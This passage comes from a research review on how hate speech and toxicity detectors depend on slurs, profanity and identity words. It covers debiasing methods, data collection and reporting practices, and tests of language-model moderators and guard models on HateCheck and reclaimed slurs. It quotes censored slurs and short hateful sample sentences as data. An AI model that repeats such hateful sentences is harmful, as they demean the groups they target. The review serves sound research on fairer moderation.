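Adding the keyword-only model back at test time restored accuracy to about 94.2%. The earlier drop therefore probably happened because RoBERTa had lost access to information that the keywords carry about the labels, rather than because training had failed. The experiment can't show whether that information is about toxicity or about how annotators react to swearing. It would help considerably to have new annotators label the roughly 400 newly missed tweets using a definition that requires an attack.

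A separate test suggests that the method did make RoBERTa rely more on other evidence. The test uses 3,000 sentences that people wrote for an earlier project. Of these, 300 are toxic but contain hardly any profanity, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Both versions were better at detecting the toxic sentences than ordinary RoBERTa, although no model did well.

### Filtering and reweighting the training data

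Another approach removes training posts that are too easy, on the theory that a model gets these right by using shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods on Founta, each keeping a third of the training tweets. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on part of the data and discards the held-out posts that most of them label correctly. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each post's correct label during training, so researchers can keep only the hard posts.

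| Training tweets | Correlation between profanity and "toxic" | False-positive rate on harmless profanity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 0.60 | 68.0% | 93.9% |
| Hardest third | 0.58 | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Easiest third | 0.77 | 60.3% | 94.0% |

Filtering the training data weakened the link between profanity and the toxic label but barely changed the detector. The link was strongest among the easiest tweets, yet the model trained on them had the lowest false-positive rate. Results for some of these models varied by three or four points between training runs, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, a weaker link in the training data doesn't guarantee a detector that depends less on profanity.

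One reason may be that 0.58 is still a strong correlation. But Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, weakened thousands of links between words and labels at once, and the models they trained were still biased. Their two tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions are duplicates. They weighted the training examples to balance every common word as evenly as possible between the labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but they still did better on examples where words had their usual label.

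In one of their datasets, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 sentence pairs labelled as contradictions and in only 13 with either of the other two labels. To balance the three labels for this word, each of the 13 pairs would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction pair (own calculation). Training would then depend heavily on those few examples, and the model would learn little about how else the word can appear. Harmless uses of slurs are similarly scarce in Founta.

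Serrano and colleagues also found that balancing single words strengthened the links between labels and pairs of neighbouring words, so a model could recover much of the original pattern from the pairs. By analogy, weakening the link between "f***ing" and abuse might leave the link between "you f***ing" and abuse intact. That would still help a moderator, because the phrase is better evidence of an attack than the single word, but other word pairs could be just as misleading as single words.

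### Relabelling tweets in African American English

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite each African American English (AAE) tweet in the training data in the English typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with an average of 84% of them.

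A detector trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 16.8% before. Its F1 on toxic tweets fell from 92.3 to 91.6. A detector trained on the hardest third of the data wrongly flagged 13.7% of harmless AAE tweets.

Relabelling had a clearer advantage on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The original detector flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling narrowed the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest third narrowed it only to 5.3. These tweets were unlabelled, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

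The rewriting often replaced the keyword. In one tweet, "that n*gga" became "that guy", and in another, "f*ck with this" became "like this". The method therefore partly tests whether a tweet would still seem toxic without its keyword. The method could also help with harmless swearing in other dialects, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure this. They advise against using it in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can introduce toxic language. They recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the tweets instead.

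### Removing or masking identity words

Ramponi and Tonelli tested two ways to keep a detector from treating words like "Muslim" and "women" as signs of hate. The first deletes these words from the training posts. The second replaces them all with one made-up token. If the detector learns to link this token to hate, it does no harm, because the token never appears in real posts. Deleting the words may instead lead the detector to link hate to the words that surrounded them.

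They trained BERT on each of their four hate speech datasets and tested each model on all four. The results below are for the model trained on Founta. The false-positive rates are for harmless posts that contain one of the identity words.

| Tested on | False-positive rate: unchanged | Deleted | Masked | Macro-F1: unchanged | Deleted | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (Founta) | 11.0% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 68.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
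| Reddit | 29.9% | 17.5% | 12.6% | 60.6 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| Gab | 41.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 66.0 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| Stormfront | 40.2% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 67.7 | 67.0 | 63.1 |

Masking reduced false positives more than deletion did on every platform, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.9 to 4.6 points. Some loss is expected because identity words are only partly spurious. However, when the team trained and tested on Reddit, masking slightly raised macro-F1 and still cut false positives by a third.

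Masking spurious words that don't refer to identity, such as "people" and "RT", had mixed results. The researchers didn't mask slurs or profanity because they considered such words potentially useful evidence of hate, so the experiment can't show whether masking would help with a reclaimed slur. Hiding every slur during training would probably make a detector miss a lot of explicit hate speech.

### Penalising reliance on a word

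A gentler option is to keep the words but discourage the detector from giving them much weight. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this for 25 identity words by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual measure of error, φ(w) is the importance of an identity word w for the prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate a word's importance, the method hides it and measures how much the hate score changes. It repeats this with different neighbouring words, supplied by a language model, and averages the results. The detector can still use "Muslim" in combination with its context, but training penalises it if the word raises the score regardless of context.

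The team trained BERT on posts from Gab and also tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the 25 words. They assumed that no article was hateful outside its quotations, so they counted any flag as a false positive.

| Method | F1 on Gab's hateful posts | *New York Times* articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
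| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty avoided as many false flags as deletion and lost less F1. The weak penalty did not lower F1 on Gab but avoided only about half as many false flags. However, news articles are an easy test because they differ from hateful posts in style as well as meaning.

After training with the penalty, BERT had at least partly swapped one set of influential words for another. Some of the new ones were keywords, which is a warning sign of keyword dependence. In the ranking of words that most raised the hate score, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places, while "b*stard" rose 814 and "poisoned" rose 357. The n-word stayed first. Kennedy and colleagues interpret the rise of insulting and dehumanising words as a sign that BERT had learned to use context. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, and it is hard to see why those would signal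 hate.

Penalising a model's reliance on a list of words can shift its bias to other words, which *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* calls "bias shift". Calabrese and colleagues suspected this in the penalised BERT model that they tested with AAA. Any team that uses such a penalty should therefore also check words that aren't on the list.

Later work also doesn't try to reduce reliance on slurs. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) excluded posts with slurs from their experiments because they considered it reasonable to treat a slur as direct evidence of toxicity.

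### Collecting and labelling posts differently

Training methods are limited to the examples in a dataset, so the alternative is to collect better ones. A first step is to stop searching for slurs. OLID's team mostly used harmless search phrases and got far fewer posts with keywords, but those keywords still predicted the offensive label well. Finding enough abuse is also harder without a word list. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes researchers who took their search terms from Reddit posts with about as many upvotes as downvotes, hoping that controversial topics would attract abuse. The tweets they found were only slightly more toxic than unfiltered ones.

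A team can also add harmless posts afterwards. The same survey describes an early experiment with identity terms that appeared mostly in toxic comments. It added harmless Wikipedia sentences containing those terms, matched to the toxic comments in length, and false positives for the terms fell. Wikipedia would be a poor source of friendly swearing, but Kurrek and colleagues' Reddit corpus has about 19,000 comments that use a slur without being derogatory (own calculation). If these were added to a Twitter dataset, though, a detector might learn that slurs are harmless only in posts that read like Reddit comments.

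More specific guidelines could improve labels, but only if they address keywords directly. In one experiment that the survey covers, the labels people gave before and after they received guidelines were highly correlated, so a definition alone may change little. Explanations of particular words, like those in Sap and colleagues' experiment, seem more promising.

### Minimally edited pairs

Another way to add contrast is to make the smallest edit to an existing post that reverses its label. For example, "you're a f***ing idiot" could become "you're a f***ing genius" (invented examples). Both posts contain the swear word, so it can't explain the difference between their labels. But if the editor deletes the swear word and softens the insult instead, the detector learns from the pair that swearing is part of what makes a post abusive.

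Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found a side effect of this kind with identity words. They trained hate speech and sexism detectors either on original posts only or on a mix of original and edited posts. They then tested the detectors on tweets that contain identity or gender words and on HateCheck, using all of its cases for the hate speech detector and only those about women for the sexism detector.

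| BERT, without and with edited posts | False-positive rate | Share of hateful or sexist posts missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |

Training on the edited posts raised macro-F1 in every test, but in three of the four it also made BERT flag more harmless posts. A simpler word-based classifier flagged more harmless posts in all four. Part of the increase arose because the classifiers flagged more posts overall. On the hate speech tweets, for instance, the word-based classifier had previously missed 93% of the hateful posts, and its false-positive rate had been low mainly because it flagged so few posts.

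Detectors trained on edits to identity or gender words tended to have the highest false-positive rates, especially on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues suggest that these edits make the detector rely on the words rather than on how people use them. Mixing in other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the false positives without lowering F1.

The study didn't report results for harmless uses of slurs or profanity separately, although some of the word lists used to pick its tweets include slurs. Training on edits that remove profanity could make detectors wrongly flag friendly swearing more often, and edits that keep it could make these errors rarer. An experiment comparing the two kinds of edits would need few resources.

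### Posts written to fool a detector

The hate speech pairs came from a dataset by Bertie Vidgen and colleagues, published in 2021 and often called DynaHate. Its annotators wrote posts that they expected a detector to get wrong. The team retrained the detector on these posts and repeated the process for several rounds. This should reduce keyword dependence, because if a detector relies on slurs, the easiest ways to fool it are to write hateful posts without slurs or non-hateful posts that contain them.

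In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) count 83% of the dataset's hateful posts as implicit, compared with 34% of the abusive posts in AbuseEval.

But adversarial writing can create its own shortcuts. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, examined the dataset's non-abusive posts about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. More than 80% were positive or neutral, contained a negation, or reported someone else's abuse in order to reject it. A detector could classify many of these correctly by looking for "not", "say" or a friendly tone, though they didn't test whether detectors do this. A good detector should take negation and reporting verbs into account, but the danger is that it treats any "not" as proof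 that a post is harmless.

### Collections of implicit abuse

Some datasets concentrate on abuse without slurs. ToxiGen, released in 2022, consists of GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups. It includes both toxic and harmless statements for every group, which makes a group's name a less reliable clue to toxicity. But the statements contain very few slurs or swear words, so they can teach a detector little about harmless uses of either.

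Datasets of implicit abuse drawn from real posts can contain strong shortcuts for detectors. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, examined Social Bias Frames, a dataset that combines tweets with posts from Stormfront and from Reddit forums for offensive jokes. Jokes made up 41% of the implicitly abusive posts they sampled. Most of the Reddit jokes were a question followed by a short answer, and more than 80% of posts in this form were abusive, so a detector could find these abusive posts by recognising the form. About 94% of posts that mentioned Jews were abusive, and deleting the mention wouldn't help much, because references to Hitler and gas would still reveal the topic.

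For this reason, they advise against simply merging datasets. If one source is mostly abusive and another mostly harmless, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart by style. Their own proposals are:

- Build a separate dataset for each kind of implicit abuse, such as stereotypes or insulting comparisons, and combine the resulting detectors at the end.
- Choose harmless examples that share the incidental features of the abusive ones. If the abusive posts all mention a group, the harmless ones should as well.
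- Use a wide range of words. They expect 1,000 posts with many different verbs to be more useful than 10,000 dominated by "kill" and "rape".
- Train on the abusive clause instead of the whole post. In a post that contains both an insult and a stereotype, a detector tends to learn the insult, so they suggest removing it.

The last proposal is the most relevant to keywords, but also the riskiest. A Twitter search for a homophobic claim found that in 76% of 50 tweets, the writer was reporting the claim and disagreed with it. The proposal is to cut the claim out of such tweets and use it as an example of abuse. But this removes the words that show the writer disagrees, and BERT already ignored such words in the AAA tests. The training data would also need many complete tweets that quote such claims to disagree with them, labelled as harmless.

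The 2021 paper has no experiments, but its advice shaped the dataset that Wiegand and colleagues published the following year. The dataset has 2,221 English sentences from Twitter, each mentioning a group followed by a negative verb. For example, "Muslims terrorize the world daily" is abusive, and "Muslims despise terrorism" is not. Wiegand and colleagues used 965 different verbs, took about one sentence per user, removed hashtags and left out sentences with abusive words.

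About 56% of the sentences are abusive, so neither the mention of a group nor a negative tone predicts the label. This is good evidence that careful sampling can remove known shortcuts. Like ToxiGen, the dataset has no keywords, so it can't help with harmless keyword use. A companion set could apply the same method to slurs, with each slur appearing in both attacks and harmless posts from the same platform.

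### Separating intent from style

Zhao and colleagues propose CADET, a training method designed to separate what a writer intends from how the writer says it. It uses causal representation learning, which here means dividing the model's internal description of a post into four parts that correspond to assumed causes: the writer's motivation, the target, the style (explicit or implicit) and the context, such as the platform. The model predicts hate from the motivation part alone. During training, CADET also switches the style between explicit and implicit and penalises any change in the prediction.

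CADET was trained on explicit hate speech and tested on implicit hate speech, where slurs are a much less useful cue. It had the highest F1 on each of four datasets, scoring 0.96, 0.79, 0.67 and 0.84. On AbuseEval, the hardest of the four, the next best method scored 0.62.

The comparison with ordinary BERT probably reflects how the experiment was set up more than it reflects keyword dependence. On AbuseEval, BERT had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.14, for an F1 of 0.25. About 14% of AbuseEval's tweets are abusive once the explicit abuse is left out (own calculation), so BERT must have flagged practically everything. A detector that relied on slurs would instead miss most implicit abuse.

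A second test checks more directly for reliance on keywords. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 reword 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets to remove slurs and direct insults while keeping their meaning and target. Human checkers kept 375. CADET scored a macro-F1 of 0.76 on these, compared with 0.68 for the next best method and 0.56 for HateBERT. However, GPT-4's euphemisms may differ from the ones people use. Rewording hateful tweets also doesn't test for false flags on friendly swearing or reclaimed slurs, so CADET might have become better at finding veiled hate without learning when a slur is harmless.

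### What to report about a dataset and a detector

Ramponi and Tonelli propose that every new dataset come with an "artifacts statement". The statement lists the words most strongly linked to each label of interest (at least ten per label), defines each label, and explains how the team calculated the links and prepared the text. They have released code that produces the list. If Waseem's dataset had come with one, readers would have seen "football" and "commentator" near the top before training a model on it.

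A list of top words doesn't show how common harmless keyword use is, so the statement should also include the exact lexicon and a table of counts like Yin and Zubiaga's. Slurs and profanity need separate counts because the Founta dataset has many harmless tweets with swear words but very few with slurs, and a combined count would hide that difference.

Test scores should be split in the same way. The two most useful figures are the false-positive rate on harmless posts with a keyword and the recall on abusive posts without one. A method that improves only one may simply have changed how often the detector flags posts, so papers should report both, along with the number of posts each is based on. If a detector flags 12 of 14 harmless tweets with slurs, the rate is 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96% (own calculation), so a group that small is not enough to compare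 training methods.

Serrano and colleagues' significance test can help with larger groups. It compares a detector's accuracy on posts where a word has its usual label and posts where it doesn't, then calculates how often a gap at least that large would arise if the same number of errors fell at random. A significant gap is a sign of dependence, although posts in the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

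Splitting the scores doesn't fix biased labels, so before concluding that a remedy made a detector worse, researchers should have people relabel a sample of the posts on which the old and new versions disagree, without showing them the original labels or either version's prediction.

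## Do large language models used as moderators also depend on keywords?

On short written test cases, current language models miss far less implicit hate than a word list does. Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse still cause false flags. There is less evidence on real posts, and most of it covers models from 2024 or earlier.

A large language model can moderate posts without being fitted to a labelled dataset. The operator puts a policy and the post in the prompt and asks for a label. A model used this way hasn't learned from Founta's training tweets that a swear word nearly always means "toxic", but it may have picked up similar associations from its general training text or from safety training that teaches it which language to avoid. Franzese and colleagues hid each word from the model when building their lexicon because they expected a model trained on recent text and modern moderation policies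 to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been derogatory.

Language models may not even be independent of the old datasets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) considers it highly likely that they were trained on the text of datasets collected from Twitter, although it is harder to tell whether they were also trained on the labels.

Language models do this job in three forms:

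- General models such as GPT-4o, which get their instructions only from the prompt.
- Models that researchers have fine-tuned on the older hate speech datasets.
- Dedicated safety classifiers, or guard models, which companies and research groups train specifically for moderation. Llama Guard 4 applies its own list of harms by default, although *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how to replace that list. Others, including the models in *CoPE* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), can apply a policy that the operator writes.

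### Prompted models on HateCheck

Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) tested four current models on all 3,728 HateCheck cases in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked the models to label each case "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining the terms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966.

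That average could hide frequent errors on reclaimed slurs. Only 81 of the cases test them, and getting every one wrong would lower balanced accuracy by only about 3.5 points (own calculation). Wang and Song don't report a separate error rate for these cases, but some of their results suggest that keyword dependence persists. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people (13 cases, eight of them with reclaimed slurs) and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to challenge it, even though its explanations identified the quotations.

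Changing one identity word could also change the label. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This dependence on single words differs from that of older detectors, which tended to treat identity words as signs of hate.

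*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates by type of case for older models. It tested three open models with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the results.

| Errors on HateCheck | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs flagged | 71% | under 24% | 48% |
| Harmless profanity flagged | 6% | under 24% | 26% |
| Quoted hate speech flagged | 94% | 77% | 85% |
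| Implicit hate missed | under 6% | 42% | 29% |

The "under" figures are upper limits inferred from the paper's ranking of errors. Llama 3 caught nearly all implicit hate but flagged most reclaimed slurs. Mistral did roughly the opposite, and missed 39% of hateful cases that contained a slur. So these models don't share one bias towards or against keywords, and results for one don't reliably predict results for another. All three flagged most quotations of hate speech, whereas MiniMax flagged only 16% in 2026.

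*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 cases that passed checks by native speakers. The team prompted OpenAI's o3, Gemini, DeepSeek and nine open models. Most models did well on threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on posts that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it, had trouble with negated hate, and were uneven on implicit hate. The suite has no tests for reclaimed slurs because the team found no equivalents in these languages.

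### Dedicated safety classifiers on HateCheck

Sabadin and colleagues ran three guard models on the same English HateCheck cases they used to test their word list and toxicity classifier. The harmless cases include neutral mentions of identity groups, friendly profanity, reclaimed slurs and quoted hate speech.

| System | Harmless cases flagged (of 973) | Implicit hate missed (of about 140) | AUC |
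|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

AUC is the probability that a system gives a random hateful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The word list gives no scores, so its figure is balanced accuracy. Individual annotators reached 0.99 by the same measure.

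Detectors now miss much less implicit hate, but they do not reliably raise fewer false flags. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases than the word list did. It also had the highest AUC, so part of the problem is its threshold for flagging, and raising that threshold would probably remove some false flags but increase misses. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs, compared with 60% to 82% for the four detectors that HateCheck tested in 2021.

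Sabadin and colleagues used these guard models outside their intended task. The models were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and the researchers presented each case as such a request. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so it may have been in the models' training data. The improvement doesn't carry over to every language. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

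### Reclaimed slurs in real posts

Chance and Chang compared four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Across the 300 community-annotated posts, agreement with the annotators' majority label (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. On posts containing the n-word, almost every system scored below chance.

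WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Models built for moderation did not consistently do better than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but Omni-Moderation did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

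The annotators judged each post assuming its writer belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't know, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable caution. Information about the writer might help, but *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) added an estimate of whether each user belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and did about as well as a strong BERT baseline without it. All eight systems that Chance and Chang tested are at least a generation old, so their results can't show how a current model would do on these posts.

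### Does a written policy or reasoning help?

Including a written policy in the prompt has produced mixed results. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The gap for women narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when it was added. Its output sometimes included the explanation that the definition didn't cover them. The experiment used only sentences that exist for all seven groups in HateCheck, which excluded the reclaimed slurs, so it can't show whether a definition helps with them.

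Chance and Chang's experiment included reclaimed slurs. Defining reclaimed and derogatory use brought the judgments of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators', but moved those of Llama 3 and WildChat further away. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but much of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient overall. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

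*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested whether a policy can override a model's default moderation behaviour. It used 500 tweets from the Davidson dataset: 150 labelled hate speech, 200 offensive and 150 neither. Without a policy, Llama 3.1 8B marked 75% of the tweets for removal and Mistral 7B marked 83%. These must have included at least 23 tweets labelled neither for Llama and 64 for Mistral (own calculation).

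The team then told the models to remove only explicit dehumanisation based on a protected characteristic. Llama reversed 51% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73%. Barreto and colleagues attribute the remaining removals to the lasting influence of earlier training, but many may have been correct. Llama kept about 183 removals and Mistral about 110, and up to 150 of the tweets in each case could be hate speech that the new policy also bans (own calculation). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that old associations persist despite a written policy.

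There is even less evidence about reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Ng and colleagues' tests before fine-tuning, the reasoning model o3 had the highest F1 in all eight languages compared. But o3 differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. None of these experiments compared the same model with and without reasoning on harmless uses of keywords and implicit abuse. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety would suit such a test because operators can switch its reasoning on and off.

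### Fine-tuning on the older datasets

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned the nine open models on older social media datasets, using up to 5,000 posts from each. For Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, they used the Waseem and Hovy tweets and HateXplain, which contains Twitter and Gab posts. Seven of the nine models improved on the Singlish test cases, and Gemma's F1 rose from 74 to 86. But on Mandarin, seven of the nine got worse, and Gemma's F1 fell from 77 to 65. The team suspects the Mandarin training data had too few of the disguised spellings included in the test.

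They report that precision improved overall, so a larger share of the flags were correct. Fine-tuning on old data therefore doesn't always make a language model flag more harmless posts. But the test included no reclaimed slurs, and the experiment didn't compare training sets with stronger and weaker keyword dependence, so it can't show whether the models learned a keyword shortcut.

*From Specialization to Generalization* reports that models tuned on hate speech datasets clearly outperform simple prompting. That advantage is hard to interpret when the test labels come from similar datasets, because tuning can teach a model to copy the annotators' labeling habits as well as to understand text better.

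### How a better reader can get a lower score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, and abuse means an attack on someone. Of the 300 posts with a keyword, 150 are attacks and 150 are friendly swearing, but the annotators labelled 280 as abusive, including all the attacks. Of the 700 posts without a keyword, 60 are attacks, but the annotators noticed only 20.

| Macro-F1 in this invented example | Against the dataset's labels | Against the correct labels |
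|---|---|---|
| Model that identifies every attack correctly | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Rule that flags every keyword | 0.95 | 0.72 |

A model that judges every post correctly loses points for leaving alone 130 friendly posts that the annotators labelled abusive, and for flagging 40 attacks that they missed. Fine-tuning it on posts labelled in the same way would raise its score but make it worse at moderation.

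HateXplain may be a real example. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested three models on 500 posts, giving them the dataset's definitions of hate speech, offensive language and normal posts. Macro-F1 was 58.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 58.3 for Gemma 4 and 52.9 for GLM-5.2. Fine-tuned BERT models, which are far smaller and older, score 67 to 69 on HateXplain.

The models also labelled 41% to 55% of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group as hate speech. Badhe and Tiwari attribute this to keyword associations from pretraining. They used a second model to write ten rules based on mistakes on 480 labelled posts, with exceptions checked before violations. Adding the rules to the prompt raised Flash-Lite's macro-F1 to 68.4 and cut the share of non-hateful posts mentioning a protected group that it labelled as hate speech from 41% to 17%.

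The model may have learned from the rules to use context, or it may have learned how HateXplain's annotators distinguish hateful posts from offensive ones. The published scores can't separate these explanations, because they don't split posts by keyword and nobody relabelled the test set. The result is consistent with the problem in the invented example, but also with the models really overreacting to words.

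Prompted models don't always score lower than fine-tuned ones. On Social Bias Frames, Flash-Lite with only the written policy had an F1 of 83.9 for detecting offensive posts and 78.6 for detecting posts that target a group. The published scores for a fine-tuned BERT are 78.8 and 69.9, though on a different selection of posts. Learned rules don't always reduce false flags. On this dataset, they raised the share of harmless or merely offensive posts labelled as hate speech from 7% to 19%, but that is an increase from only two to five posts out of 27 (own calculation).

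### When a model and a label disagree, which is right?

Relabelling is the direct way to check whether a dataset's labels are right. *PANDA* (2025) took Chinese posts that existing datasets labelled hateful or offensive, filtered them with AI and had people check them. Of the first 785, annotators confirmed only 41% as hate speech, while 31% were replies opposing hate and 28% were neither. Some of that 28% may have been correctly labelled as offensive. The opposing replies are harder to explain that way, and a model that recognised them would have lost points under the old labels.

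*HateXScore* (2026) cites a post in the Latent Hatred dataset that consists of the words "hate white people" and is labeled "non-hateful". Gemma 9B classified it as hateful, which counts as an error under that label.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of hate speech rather than mistakes. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 HateCheck cases wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about three. In 24 of them, the text attacked an individual or a group that isn't protected, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts this as non-hateful, but the models applied a broader definition. Including a definition in the prompt could in principle resolve these disagreements, but it can't correct labels that violate the dataset's own definition.

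In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini matched 86.4% of 7,838 human labels. It called 748 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and 270 non-hateful that people had labelled hateful. Nobody independently reviewed these disagreements, so either the model or the human labellers could have been wrong.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 88% of the comments and with the language model Qwen on 76% (own calculation). In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, only Qwen had labelled the comment anti-immigrant, often because it assumed that a vague comment was about immigrants. On these 120 comments, the crowd's labels were more reliable than Qwen's, and scoring Qwen against them would have been fair.
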